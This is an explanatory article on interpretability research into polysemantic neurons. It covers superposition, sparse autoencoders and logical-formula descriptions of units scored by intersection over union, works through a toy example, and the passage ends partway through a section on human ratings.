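# Short symbolic descriptions of neurons with several meanings: how they are made, whether they are faithful, and whether they help users

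## Units, activations and what makes a unit polysemantic

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Engineers choose the layout of the layers, and training sets the weights, which are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. Nobody decides in advance what any particular part of the network will do, so interpretability research tries to work that out after training.

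Researchers can describe a small part of a network by watching which inputs make it respond and writing down in a few words what those inputs have in common. Sometimes this works well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers in the mid-2010s examined single neurons of language networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets, line length or negation. But many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things, and then a few words leave out a good deal. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a short history of the field, lists this among the core problems of studying neurons one at a time. Researchers have responded with descriptions that allow more than one meaning: logical formulas, lists of phrases, weighted lists and small programs.

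### Units, activations and probing datasets

A *unit* is any part of a network that yields one number for each input, and that number is the unit's *activation*. This definition follows *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025). The simplest unit is a neuron, which adds up weighted numbers from the previous layer and passes the sum through a simple function. In an image network, the unit is often a channel, a group of neurons that apply the same small filter across the whole image. A weighted sum of many neurons, which researchers call a direction, is also a unit. A unit *fires* on an input when its activation exceeds a threshold chosen by the researcher.

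To find out when a unit fires, researchers run the network on a fixed set of inputs, the *probing dataset*, and record the unit's activation on each. If the inputs are x₁ to xₙ and the unit computes the function f, this gives the list f(x₁), …, f(xₙ). Depending on the study, each activation is for a whole picture, a single pixel or a single word. The usual first step towards a description is to sort the list and look at the inputs with the highest activations.

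The list covers only what is in the dataset, so the choice of dataset can change what a neuron appears to represent. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, examined neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language network from Google. In a dataset of questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, its top sentences opened with a date and reported an event. In novels, they described people pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. Each list alone suggests a simple description of the neuron. Across four datasets, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

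### Polysemantic units and what they are confused with

A unit is *polysemantic* if it fires for two or more things that people regard as unrelated. The standard example, from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether cats and cars shared some subtle visual property, the researchers used feature visualisation, which adjusts an image step by step to raise a unit's activation. The resulting images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a shared property.

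Such units are a nuisance for anyone who wants to trace how a network works. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, Olah and colleagues point out, the one connection between them stands for 25 possible relations. And the units are common. A history of the subject on the Alignment Forum, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, cites a study of a small language model whose neurons fired on 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. (Counts for an image network come with the logical formulas that produced them.)

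Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a neuron is polysemantic only if it fires strongly for two distinct concepts and changing those activations by hand also changes the network's behaviour with respect to both. Most of the descriptions that follow use the looser definition, which concerns firing alone. Under either definition, people judge whether the concepts are unrelated, and they can be wrong.

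A unit that responds to one *broad concept* can be mistaken for a unit with several meanings. A concept is a property that an input or part of an input has or lacks, such as "contains a cat". Oikarinen and colleagues imagine six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit that fires on the first three. The unit could be described as "dogs; cats" or as "pets", so counting phrases is a poor way to count meanings. The six pictures also cannot show whether the unit responds to pets in general or only to dogs and cats, since it would fire on the same three pictures either way. Testing it on a picture of a hamster would help distinguish the two. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) treats having several meanings as a matter of degree. It uses a language model to convert a unit's several phrases into vectors and measures how similar they are, so "dogs;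 cats" should come out closer to a single meaning than "cats; cars".

A unit can also track a single concept that nobody has named. Olah and colleagues were at first confused by a family of neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1 that turned out to respond to fine detail on one side of a small image patch and smooth texture on the other. This pattern is a good clue to the edge of an object against a blurred background, but it has no everyday name, and a reader who sorts pictures by the objects in them could easily see a jumble. The researchers supported their interpretation by rendering artificial images with the pattern in various orientations and by examining the weights. Barez and colleagues accordingly define a concept as a reusable piece of information that need not have a natural human description.

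Calling the cat-and-car neuron polysemantic assumes that "cat or car" is not a single concept. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) discuss this problem in *Toy Models of Superposition* for what they call features, the properties of the input that a network represents. If any function of the input could be a feature, "cat or car" would be one. They reject that definition because features seem to be basic abstractions that form again and again in different networks, and "cat or car" looks like a mixture of two of them. Their working definition of a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably give a neuron of its own. They admit that this is slightly circular, and it is hard to apply because it depends on a network that nobody has built. In practice, researchers judge by whether people can see a connection between the inputs that activate a neuron after looking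 hard for one.

Finally, *noise* can look like polysemanticity. A unit with a single meaning may sometimes fire on something irrelevant, and people may find patterns in the top examples of a unit with no meaning at all. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested the second possibility. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were a unit's top ten or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 14% of the random sets and in 80% of the neurons' sets, so chance alone does not explain the patterns. But they also found patterns in 82% of the sets from random directions, which are randomly drawn weighted sums of neurons. BERT places similar sentences near each other, so the sentences at the extreme end of almost any direction will resemble one another. A coherent list is therefore weak evidence that a unit means what the list suggests, and several coherent lists are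 weak evidence that it has several meanings.

### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic units is *superposition*, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) summarizes the argument with the pigeonhole principle. With more features than neurons, not every feature can have its own neuron, so some neurons must respond to several features.

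*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the smallest case, two features and one number, to show how a network can store more features than it has units and still read them back. Let f₁ and f₂ each be 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and let the layer store only h = f₁ − f₂. A later layer can read the first feature as h and the second as −h, replacing negative values with 0. Both readings are right unless both features are present, in which case h is 0 and the later layer reads both as absent. If each feature appears independently with probability p, this error has probability p², or one input in 400 for features that appear one time in twenty. The scheme depends on replacing negative values with 0. A layer that could only scale and shift h would account for at most half of the variation in either feature, however rare the features are.

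Real layers have many neurons, which lets them represent far more features than they have neurons. We can treat a layer's activations as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and each feature as a direction in that space. Only n directions can be exactly perpendicular in n dimensions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Using almost perpendicular directions causes interference, because one feature's presence looks like a faint presence of others. Rare features seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere with each other.

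Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five made-up features into two dimensions, without specifying how the features should be arranged. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

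This shows that superposition can happen and produce polysemantic neurons, but not that it is the cause in any given large network. Polysemantic neurons can arise in at least two other ways. Shi and colleagues describe the simplest, in which two features are assigned to two neurons, one each, and the arrangement is then rotated by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, though there are enough neurons for the features and no information is lost. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) reports polysemantic neurons in networks with fewer features than neurons. Its proposed explanation is that overlapping ways of encoding a computation vastly outnumber non-overlapping ones, so training is more likely to land on an overlapping one and stay there. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained network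 is due to each cause. The cause makes little difference to a description of when a unit fires, but it matters a great deal for efforts to replace polysemantic units with cleaner ones.

### Sparse autoencoder features

A *sparse autoencoder* is the main tool for attempting that replacement. It is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few parts out of a long list. If h is the layer's activation vector, the sparse autoencoder produces

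h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

where each d is a fixed direction, each z says how strongly that part is present, and m is much larger than the number of neurons in the layer. Training penalises both the error of the reconstruction and the total size of the z's, which pushes most of them to zero on any one input. Each z is a *sparse autoencoder feature*. It yields one number per input, so it is a unit like any other, and researchers describe it in the same ways. The hope is that if the layer really does hold many rare features in superposition, the parts will match them one to one. Saphra and Wiegreffe note the assumptions behind this: that concepts combine by simple addition and that they are naturally sparse.

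*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) compared the most active units for four concepts and found less overlap among sparse autoencoder features than among the original neurons. Still, more than 18% of the top features were among the most active for all four concepts.

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) offers a reason why mixing persists in sparse autoencoders. Training favours accuracy with few active parts, so it favours a part that covers two concepts if the two often occur together. Suppose inputs contain three equally strong concepts on average, and the autoencoder may use two parts on average. If each part stands for one concept, one concept's worth of error must remain. A part that combines two concepts that often occur together can remove some of that error without increasing the average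 number of active parts. Requiring each part to have a single meaning can never improve the best available tradeoff between accuracy and the number of active parts, and it often worsens it. This general result doesn't need simplifying assumptions, such as perpendicular concepts, but the proofs of how much the tradeoff worsens do. The combinations should also look different from those in neurons. Superposition causes the least error for features that rarely occur together, like the cat and the car, while this mechanism combines concepts that often do.

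The exceptions include important features. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined more than 600 sparse autoencoders. They gave a language model the description of a feature and asked it to rank three inputs by how strongly they activated that feature. For the quarter of features that carried the largest share of the total activation, the model got the order exactly right 61.8% of the time, against 64.1% for the rest. Guessing would give about 17%, so the descriptions are informative in both groups. The gap is small, and two of the seven designs did not show it reliably, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if the features with the most activation were the cleanest.

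### Symbolic summaries and a toy unit

A *symbolic summary* of a unit is a short human-readable statement that says when the unit fires. "Description" will do as a shorter name. A small invented example shows what such a statement has to cope with. Take a probing dataset of 20 pictures and a unit that fires on six of them:

| Pictures | Number | Unit fires on |
|---|---|---|
| Cats, by day | 3 | 3 |
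| Cat, at night | 1 | 0 |
| Cars, by day | 2 | 2 |
| Car, at night | 1 | 0 |
| Red sofa | 1 | 1 |
| Other things | 12 | 0 |

One person might describe this unit as "cats" and another as "cats; cars". The description could also be a formula, such as "cat OR car" or "(cat OR car) AND NOT night". It could be a weighted list, with positive weights for cats and cars and a negative one for night, or a program that checks for the same properties in turn. The red sofa may be a third meaning or a stray response, and one picture is not enough to tell which.

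A description is *faithful* if it matches what the unit does. It is predictively faithful if it correctly describes when the unit fires, and causally faithful if it correctly describes how the unit affects the network's output. A description can be faithful in one of these ways without the other. In a sparse autoencoder for a small language model, Zhang and Wang found one feature that fired on "the" and another that fired on possessives such as "whose". The first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times. Yet adding either feature's direction to the network's activations raised the score of the same next word by nearly the same amount.

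The other question is whether the description helps a user, especially one with no training in machine learning, understand what the model will do or judge when to rely on it. A faithful description does not necessarily help. For the toy unit, a long formula that mentions every object, colour and time of day could match all 20 pictures but be useless to someone who only wants to know whether the network will recognise their car in the dark. The description "cats" is easy to understand but leaves out the cars.

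## Descriptions written as logical formulas

The formula "(cat OR car) AND NOT night" is either true or false of any labelled picture, so a computer can check it against a unit by counting how often the two match. This is fast enough to try thousands of formulas and keep the one that matches best. Researchers have mostly done this with image networks, for which large collections of labelled pictures exist.

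### One concept per unit

The method extends a simpler one, in which each unit gets a single concept. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) merged several collections of labelled pictures into a probing dataset called Broden. Its 1,197 concepts include objects, parts of objects, materials, textures, colours and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several. For example, a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

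The researchers ran image networks on these pictures. Their units were channels, which yield an activation at every position in a picture, so each unit produced a coarse map of where it responded. They enlarged the map to the size of the picture and set a threshold for each unit so that it fired at the 0.5% of positions with its highest activations. Then they compared those positions with the positions that carried each label. The score for the match is *intersection over union*, or IoU:

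IoU = (positions where the unit fires and the concept is present) / (positions where at least one of the two is true)

IoU ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). The concept with the highest IoU becomes the unit's description.

For the toy unit, we can treat each picture as one position. Four pictures show cats, and the unit fires on three of them. It also fires on three pictures without a cat, so seven pictures either show a cat or make the unit fire, and "cat" scores 3/7. "Car" scores 2/7, so the unit's description would be "cat", with no mention of cars. Bau and colleagues knew that a unit could match several concepts, but they kept only the best match because they wanted to count how many different concepts a layer detects.

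The labels agree fairly well with human judgement in later layers. Among units that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer of one network, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels as descriptions of the image patches with the highest activations, compared with 91% of the phrases that other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues also replaced the 256 units of the last convolutional layer with random mixtures of them, which preserves all the information in the layer, and found 80% fewer distinct concepts. By this measure, single units are better candidates for a short description than random directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues found no such advantage for BERT's neurons, though they used a looser test of whether people could see any pattern.

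### Building a formula from several concepts

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the threshold and the score but allowed formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Suppose the toy pictures have labels for cats, cars, sofas and night. Some possible formulas score as follows:

| Formula | Pictures that fit | Of these, unit fires on | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
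| cat | 4 | 3 | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| cat OR car | 7 | 5 | 5/8 = 0.63 |
| cat OR car OR sofa | 8 | 6 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| (cat OR car) AND NOT night | 5 | 5 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

Call a picture a *hit* if it fits the formula and the unit fires on it, and an *extra* if it fits the formula but the unit does not fire. The unit fires on six pictures in all, so

IoU = hits / (6 + extras).

"Cat" has three hits and one extra, the cat at night. Adding "OR car" brings two more hits and another extra, the car at night. Adding "AND NOT night" removes both extras and keeps all five hits. In general, OR can only add hits and extras, while AND and AND NOT can only remove them.

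If formulas are limited to three concepts, the sofa stays unexplained, because adding "AND NOT night" raises the score more than adding "OR sofa". With a fourth concept, "((cat OR car) AND NOT night) OR sofa" would score 6/6. But the score would rise by the same amount if the unit fired on the sofa by accident.

Mu and Andreas had 1,105 concepts for their image network, which gives billions of possible formulas with only three concepts. They therefore used *beam search*, which builds formulas one concept at a time. It scores each concept on its own and keeps the best ten. It then extends each of the ten with every other concept, using each connective, and again keeps the best ten. This repeats until the formulas reach the maximum length. For the toy unit, keeping one formula at each step would be enough. The best formula is "cat" at the first step, "cat OR car" at the second and "(cat OR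 car) AND NOT night" at the third.

### Results for 512 image units

Mu and Andreas applied the method to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, a network that classifies images of scenes such as kitchens and streets. The mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept per unit to 0.099 with up to ten, an increase of 68%. Longer formulas brought little further gain.

Raising the maximum length leaves all the shorter formulas available, so the best available score cannot fall. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, warn that longer formulas can raise IoU artificially. How much the score rises with length varies a lot between units. Unit 0 scores 0.106 with "reception OR work surface OR bar". Adding seven more concepts, including "AND NOT bottle" and "AND NOT drawer", raises this to 0.107,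 which is too small a gain to justify the extra reading. Unit 16 responds to gyms, windmills and other things, and its score rises from 0.031 with one concept to 0.064 with three and 0.112 with ten.

Longer formulas also distinguish between units that share a one-concept label. When each unit was described by one concept, 15 units had the label "pool table" and 12 had "house", and only 42% of the labels in use belonged to a single unit. With three concepts, 97% of the formulas belonged to a single unit. Mu and Andreas take this as a sign that the units are specialised, but the evidence is weak because two formulas count as different even if they differ in one word.

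The researchers then looked by hand at 128 randomly chosen units and their ten-concept formulas. They judged that 40 of the units, or 31%, were polysemantic. Unit 21, for example, has the three-concept formula "bookcase OR fire station OR book". The other 88 seemed to respond to something coherent:

- For 50 units, the words in the formula are clearly related, as with names of towers or things found in bathrooms.
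- For 28 units, the words look unrelated, but the pictures share a visual pattern.
- Ten units respond to a narrower version of a labelled concept. The formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" is an example.

### When unrelated words describe one thing

A one-concept label can mislead. The best one for unit 106 is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula scores 0.17 and lists bullrings, pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields, tennis courts and more, while excluding football fields and railings. The list makes it clear that the unit responds to sports grounds in general, so the formula has many terms but roughly one meaning.

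In other cases the list is no help. One unit has the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which reads like a textbook case of polysemanticity. According to Mu and Andreas, the unit detects vertical rails. Cradles, buses and fire escapes all have them, but Broden has no label for vertical rails, so no search over its labels could return the right answer. The formula is a list of places where vertical rails turn up. (Labels from another model can make it easier to add a missing concept, as La Rosa and Gilpin do in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025).)

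A reader who saw only the formulas could easily have counted the 28 units with unrelated words as polysemantic, along with the 40 that were, and concluded that 68 of the 128 units, more than half, had several meanings.

A formula can also suggest a single meaning when the unit has several. Unit 4's formula, "courthouse OR throne room OR ballroom", suggests grand interiors, but Mu and Andreas judged the unit polysemantic, with columns and chandeliers as its two main meanings. Units that detect different things can also have nearly identical formulas. Unit 3 has "auditorium OR movie theater OR theater" and unit 17 has "auditorium OR conference center OR movie theater", but Mu and Andreas concluded from the pictures that unit 3 detects screens and unit 17 detects flat areas. Scene labels cover the whole picture, so a formula made of scenes may identify the room without identifying what in the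 room the unit responds to.

The 31% figure depends on these judgements, and people are good at finding patterns. Mu and Andreas describe unit 5, whose formula is "slum OR toilet OR pantry", as a detector of debris. They may well be right, but a stricter judge might have called the unit polysemantic.

### A language network in which better descriptions went with worse performance

Mu and Andreas also applied the method to a *natural language inference* network, which takes two sentences and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Here a concept is a simple property of the pair, such as the word "man" appearing in the first sentence, a noun appearing in the second, or the two sentences sharing more than 75% of their words. The researchers used 10,000 sentence pairs, counted a unit as firing whenever its activation was above zero, and left out units that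 fired on fewer than 500 pairs.

Many of the resulting formulas describe crude rules. Unit 39 fires when the second sentence contains "nobody", with a few exceptions, and its formula has an IoU of 0.465. Unit 870 fires mainly when "man" appears in the first sentence but not in the second. Both units push the network towards answering "contradiction". In the training data, "nobody" often goes with contradictions, but a sentence can contain "nobody" without contradicting anything.

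For each unit, Mu and Andreas measured the whole network's accuracy on the inputs where that unit fired and compared it with the unit's IoU. The correlation was 0.31 in the image network and −0.60 in the language network, so the language network did worse on inputs that activated well-described units. Their explanation is that the real language task is too complex for rules about single words, so a unit that such a rule describes well has probably learned a shortcut. For images, the labels name objects and places that do matter for recognising a scene.

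These correlations across units do not show that the well-described units caused the errors. Mu and Andreas came closer to a causal test when they used some formulas to design inputs that changed the network's answer. But the correlations do show that a clear and accurate description of a unit is no reason to trust the network, since in this case better-described units were associated with more errors.

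### Finding the best formula with certainty

Beam search can miss the best formula because it finds a formula only if every shorter version it builds along the way also scores well. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) gives an example from a ResNet-18. The best three-concept formula for unit 56 is "(table OR chair) AND dining room", with an IoU of 0.0508. Adding one concept at a time, beam search can reach this formula only through "table OR chair". That shorter formula presumably scores poorly because tables and chairs appear in many kinds of rooms, and only "AND dining room" excludes the others. Beam search dropped it before adding "AND dining room" and returned "(table AND dining room) OR lamp" instead, with an IoU of 0.0451.

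La Rosa and Gilpin developed a search that is guaranteed to find the best formula without scoring every one. It uses simple counts to calculate the highest and lowest IoU each formula could have, and discards any formula whose highest possible IoU is below another formula's lowest.

For the toy unit, suppose we know only that "cat" has three hits and one extra, and that "car" has two hits and one extra. If the two labels never occur together, "cat OR car" has five hits and two extras. If they overlap as much as possible, it has three hits and one extra. Its IoU is therefore at least 3/(6 + 2), or 0.38, using the fewest hits and most extras, and at most 5/(6 + 1), or 0.71, using the most hits and fewest extras.

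La Rosa and Gilpin narrow this range by splitting the hits and extras into places with exactly one label and places with several. A place with one label cannot be part of an overlap, so the effect of each connective on it is certain. OR keeps it, AND with a different concept removes it, and AND NOT with a different concept leaves it alone. In the toy data, the daytime cats and cars have one label each, so "cat OR car" has exactly five hits. The night pictures have two labels each, so the number of extras is still uncertain. The range shrinks to between 5/8 and 5/7, and the true value is 5/8. (The program also records which pairs of labels never overlap, and this would settle such a small case outright.)

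The same reasoning can eliminate many formulas at once. "Sofa" has one hit, and neither AND nor AND NOT can add more, so a formula that starts with "sofa" and continues with only those connectives can score at most 1/6. "Cat" alone scores 3/7, so the search can drop all such formulas without scoring them. If a formula may still grow through OR, the program calculates the highest score it could reach by counting as many new hits as the remaining concepts could bring and no new extras. It examines the most promising candidates first and stops when no remaining candidate could beat the best formula found.

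For the ResNet-18 and the Broden labels, the program estimated bounds for about 128 million candidates per unit but computed the exact IoU of only 47 on average. This took about 96 minutes per unit, compared with 99 for ordinary beam search. A beam search that used the new bounds to skip weak candidates took two minutes. It returns the same formulas as ordinary beam search, so it misses the same better formulas.

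The guarantee covers only formulas built by adding one concept at a time, with each concept appearing once. It does not cover "(cat AND indoors) OR (car AND night)", which joins two pairs. This gap matters for polysemantic units, because a unit with two meanings may well have a separate condition on each. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest that capturing several parallel meanings would require both longer formulas and a freer structure.

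### How much beam search misses

Beam search missed the best formula for 9% of units in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. These figures are for Broden, a dataset whose labels often overlap. If labels never overlapped, joining two with AND would match nothing and excluding one from another with AND NOT would change nothing, so the search would have fewer chances to miss the best formula.

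The comparison used a beam of five and at most three concepts. A wider beam might miss fewer good formulas, but results for one unit suggest that Mu and Andreas's beam of ten also missed some. For unit 30, Mu and Andreas report "balcony interior OR dinette OR control tower", with an IoU of 0.088. La Rosa and Gilpin's beam search found the same three concepts with the same score, so this appears to be the same unit in the same network. Their exact search found a better three-concept formula, "(table AND dining room) OR balcony interior", which scores 0.100. Mu and Andreas's ten-concept formula for the unit scores 0.089.

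Most of the gains are much smaller. Among the ResNet-18 units with a better formula, the average IoU rose from 0.073 to 0.077, and in DenseNet-161 it rose from 0.039 to 0.041. But a small gain in score can greatly change what a reader would conclude about a unit. For unit 87, beam search returned "(alley OR corridor) AND NOT wall", while the best formula is "(floor AND corridor) OR alley". The first describes a unit that avoids walls, and the second describes one that responds to the floors of corridors.

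Two formulas can have the same score but imply different things. Beam search described one unit as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". This implies that the unit would not fire on a ball pit in a dining room, but the dataset has no such picture to test it. The exact search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which applies the exception only to flowers, where the dataset does have pictures to test it. La Rosa and Gilpin consider this formula more faithful and no harder to read, since it is no longer than the first, but they did not test how people read either one.

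### The best formula can still be a poor one

Even the best formula may match a unit badly. Mu and Andreas's average IoU for formulas of ten concepts is 0.099. If a formula with that IoU covers as many positions as the unit fires on, a person who used it to predict where the unit fires would miss 82% of those positions, and 82% of the positions they predicted would be wrong.

Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeded 0.04. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises this threshold as surprisingly low and unexplained. Bau and colleagues defend it by arguing that changing it alters how many detectors each network has but not how the networks rank. That is reasonable for comparing networks, but it does not help someone decide whether to believe the description of a particular unit.

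There are some excuses for low scores. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, point out that a unit may respond to something more specific than any label, such as the leg of a wooden stool, and that the enlarged activation map can be a few pixels out of place. The threshold also imposes a ceiling. If a unit fires at 0.5% of positions and a label covers 5% of them, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1, even if the unit never fires outside the label. (The unit may respond more weakly to the rest of the label, below the threshold.)

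A high score can be just as misleading. In Mu and Andreas's language network, the formula for unit 473 has an IoU of 0.586, higher than that of unit 39, the "nobody" unit. The formula is true if the first sentence contains a noun and the second contains none of the words "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody", which holds for almost any pair of sentences. A formula that is always true can't distinguish between inputs, but its IoU equals the share of inputs on which the unit fires, so it scores above 0.5 for any unit that fires on more than half of them. Mu and Andreas rightly list the meaning of unit 473 as unclear.

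Near-ties are another problem. For unit 41 of the ResNet-18, the best formula is "(pink AND mountain) OR butcher's shop", with an IoU of 0.0691, but beam search found "butcher's shop OR rubble OR meat", with an IoU of 0.0687. Many people would find butcher's shops and meat a more plausible combination than butcher's shops and pink mountains. IoU doesn't measure plausibility, and the best formula's score doesn't show that a very different formula scored almost as high.

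The choice of score also affects the result. In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) worry that small positive IoUs may be due to chance. They search for the same kind of formula but score it by how often a random picture that fits the formula activates the unit more strongly than a random picture that does not. Guessing would give a score of 0.5, and a standard statistical test can check whether a result is due to chance. This score tends to favour narrow formulas, so the researchers can require a formula to fit a minimum share of the pictures. For one unit of another ResNet-18, they found "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", which fits 0.3% of the pictures and scores 0.96. When they required broader coverage, they found "public transport OR motor vehicle AND NOT car", which fits 1.6% and scores 0.82. Changing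 this setting therefore changed the same unit's description from a few kinds of large vehicle to most vehicles other than cars.

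## Which concepts and which activations a formula covers

Before searching for a formula, a researcher must decide which concepts it may use and which activations count as firing. For their image network, Mu and Andreas used the Broden labels and the top 0.5% of each unit's activations. Their formulas therefore can't include concepts that Broden doesn't label, and they don't describe the other 99.5% of activations. Researchers have since tried to cover more concepts and more of the activations.

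### Describing five ranges of activation

La Rosa and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that networks use several ranges of activation to reach their decisions, and that moving the threshold changes the formulas. Their method, *clustered compositional explanations*, gives each unit five formulas instead of one. It uses k-means, a standard algorithm for grouping similar numbers, to split the unit's non-zero activations on the probing dataset into five ranges. For each range, the method counts the unit as firing wherever its activation falls inside that range and searches for the formula with the highest IoU. With more than five ranges, several got almost the same formula.

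Five searches per unit would be slow, so the program uses quick estimates to skip weak candidates. In a test on 100 units, this reduced exact IoU computations from about 39,700 per unit to 129. La Rosa and Gilpin's later exact search also uses quick estimates to skip weak candidates.

For some units, the formulas become more specific as the activation rises. Unit 455 of a ResNet-18, for example, responds to streets in increasingly specific settings. Within a picture, the weaker activations often surround the object that causes the strong ones. For other units, the formulas contain unrelated concepts in different activation ranges. Those for unit 368 include windmills, closets and amusement parks, so a formula for the top range alone would omit some of what the unit responds to.

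La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units by hand and judged about 85% of them polysemantic, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found for the highest activations. Much of this increase is expected, because La Rosa and colleagues counted a unit as having one meaning only if the formulas for all its activation ranges were related. They also warn that these judgements are subjective.

### Why the weakest activations get the highest scores

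*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* reports the average IoU in each range for the 512 units of a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes. The last column of the table comes from La Rosa and colleagues' earlier study of 128 units in the same kind of network.

| Range of activations | Average IoU with human labels | Share of units with a default formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.219 | 93% |
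| 2 | 0.132 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.102 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.070 | 0% |

The formulas fit best in the lowest activation range, but this doesn't mean that weak activations represent concepts more clearly. Most formulas in that range combine colours and very common things, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few turn up for many units. La Rosa and colleagues found formulas of this kind in every range when they ran the method on untrained networks, which have learned no concepts. They call these formulas default labels, which the search returns when the activations have no real connection to any concept.

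Default formulas can score well because they cover large areas. Suppose a range of activations covers 35% of all positions, and a formula is independently true at 35% of positions. Both will hold at about 12% of positions and at least one at about 58%, which gives an IoU of 0.21. If each covered only 2% of positions, the IoU by chance would be about 0.01. These percentages are invented, but they show how an IoU of 0.219 in the lowest range could be no better than chance while 0.070 in the highest range is well above it. The formula and the low activation range do coincide at many positions, but this overlap doesn't show what the unit detects.

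The average over all five ranges is therefore a poor measure of the method. In the 2023 study, that average was 0.15, compared with 0.08 for Mu and Andreas's method, but the score for the highest range was only 0.09.

The uninformative activations are the ones near zero, which are not always the lowest. La Rosa and colleagues also examined a layer of DenseNet-161 whose activations can be negative. In the middle range of activations, 95% of units had a default formula, compared with 5% in the lowest range and 5% in the highest. Strongly negative activations in that layer seem to correspond to specific concepts too, and a method that uses only the top 0.5% of activations would miss them.

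### Letting the user name the concepts

The list of concepts is harder to extend, because somebody normally has to outline every instance of a new concept in thousands of pictures. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* instead uses an open-vocabulary segmentation model, a network that marks the parts of a picture that match a word or phrase. The user writes a list of concepts, the model labels each pixel with the best-fitting one, and the formula search uses these labels. A user can also supply several lists, such as one of bird species and one of body parts, so that a pixel can be part of both a cardinal and a wing.

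To compare these marks with human ones, La Rosa and Gilpin gave the model the concept names from ADE20K, a dataset of scenes that people have labelled in detail. The scores were about the same, from 0.212 in the lowest range to 0.079 in the highest. The formulas were less similar, sharing 86% of their concepts in the lowest range but only 56% in the highest. Some of the differences are trivial, such as "CD player" in place of "video player". Some are errors by the segmentation model, which often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. In other cases, the pictures shared a visual pattern that was missing from the list, and the two searches produced different substitutes for it.

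The method is more useful when no suitable human labels exist. La Rosa and Gilpin first examined a network that identifies bird species using the pictures and labels of ADE20K. Units matched labels such as "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. These scores are high for this field, and the units may well fire on pool tables, but the matches reveal little about how the network tells birds apart. With pictures of birds and lists of species, colours, shapes and body parts, the average IoU in the highest activation range was 0.077, compared with 0.052 for the ADE20K labels.

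The user's list still limits the result. The model has to assign every pixel to something, so if the list lacks a concept, the model may assign its pixels to a wrong one and make that concept's marks less accurate too. If "animal" and "cat" are both on the list, the same pixels could be assigned to either. Abstract concepts such as patterns are especially difficult because these models were trained mainly on objects and other tangible things. A unit that detects vertical rails, like the one Mu and Andreas found, might therefore remain hard to describe.

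Users can improve the list of concepts after seeing the first formulas. One unit's first formula was about brand names and had an IoU of 0.093. La Rosa and Gilpin looked at the pictures, guessed that the unit responded to shops or shop windows, added those concepts and got a formula with a higher score. A wrong guess would usually do little harm, since the search would leave it out of the formula. But someone still has to think of the right concept, which takes the kind of inspection that automatic descriptions are meant to save.

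### How people rated the formulas

La Rosa and Gilpin also asked people to rate the formulas. They recruited 100 participants through Prolific, a website for online studies, and excluded three who finished suspiciously fast. All were "AI taskers", whom Prolific selects for their skill at evaluating and training AI systems, so they were neither interpretability experts nor typical members of the public.

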